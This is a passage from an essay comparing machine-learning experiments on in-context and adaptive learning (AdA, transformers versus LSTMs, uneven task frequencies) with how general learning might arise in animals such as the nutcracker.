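A later agent, AdA, could learn during a test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared it with people on 30 tasks that researchers had written by hand and kept out of its training. Both improved with repeated attempts, AdA on more than 80% of the tasks and often at least as quickly as people. This result is the best reply to the objection about inheritance, since AdA had no human text to learn from. But AdA had practised in the test world far more than the people had, and the comparison gives no evidence that it could learn outside that world.

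More recent systems such as OMNI-EPIC can't provide a cleaner test, because they rely on language models to invent their problems.

### From chosen tasks to nature

These experiments are useful because they vary one condition at a time, which nobody can do with the history of animals. They show that a network is more likely to become and remain general if it is trained on many different tasks, can't easily store them all, and can hold plenty of information about the current one. A penalty on strong connections also helps, up to a point. Any of these conditions might have a counterpart in animals. For example, a small brain in a varied habitat may be unable to store a separate rule for every situation.

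It is much harder to say how often nature provides such conditions. In each threshold experiment, the researchers drew all the tasks from one family and knew in advance that a single method could solve them. Finding food, avoiding hawks and choosing a mate may have no such method in common, so even a large number of problems like these could produce only separate skills.

Researchers also usually made every task equally common, whereas a few problems can dominate an animal's life. Singh and colleagues tested uneven frequencies in 2023. With moderate unevenness, the general ability appeared later and faded more slowly. With extreme unevenness, in which the most common character would supply about 61% of the examples, it never appeared. The nutcracker may be in a similar position because it relies on buried seeds.

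The networks were not typical either. Kirsch and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same scrambled digits. After 99 examples it labelled new digits correctly 25% of the time, compared with 74% for the transformer. Engineers had already tried many designs and kept the ones that learned well, so a transformer's success rate is weak evidence about the chances of a nervous system that nobody chose for its ability to learn.
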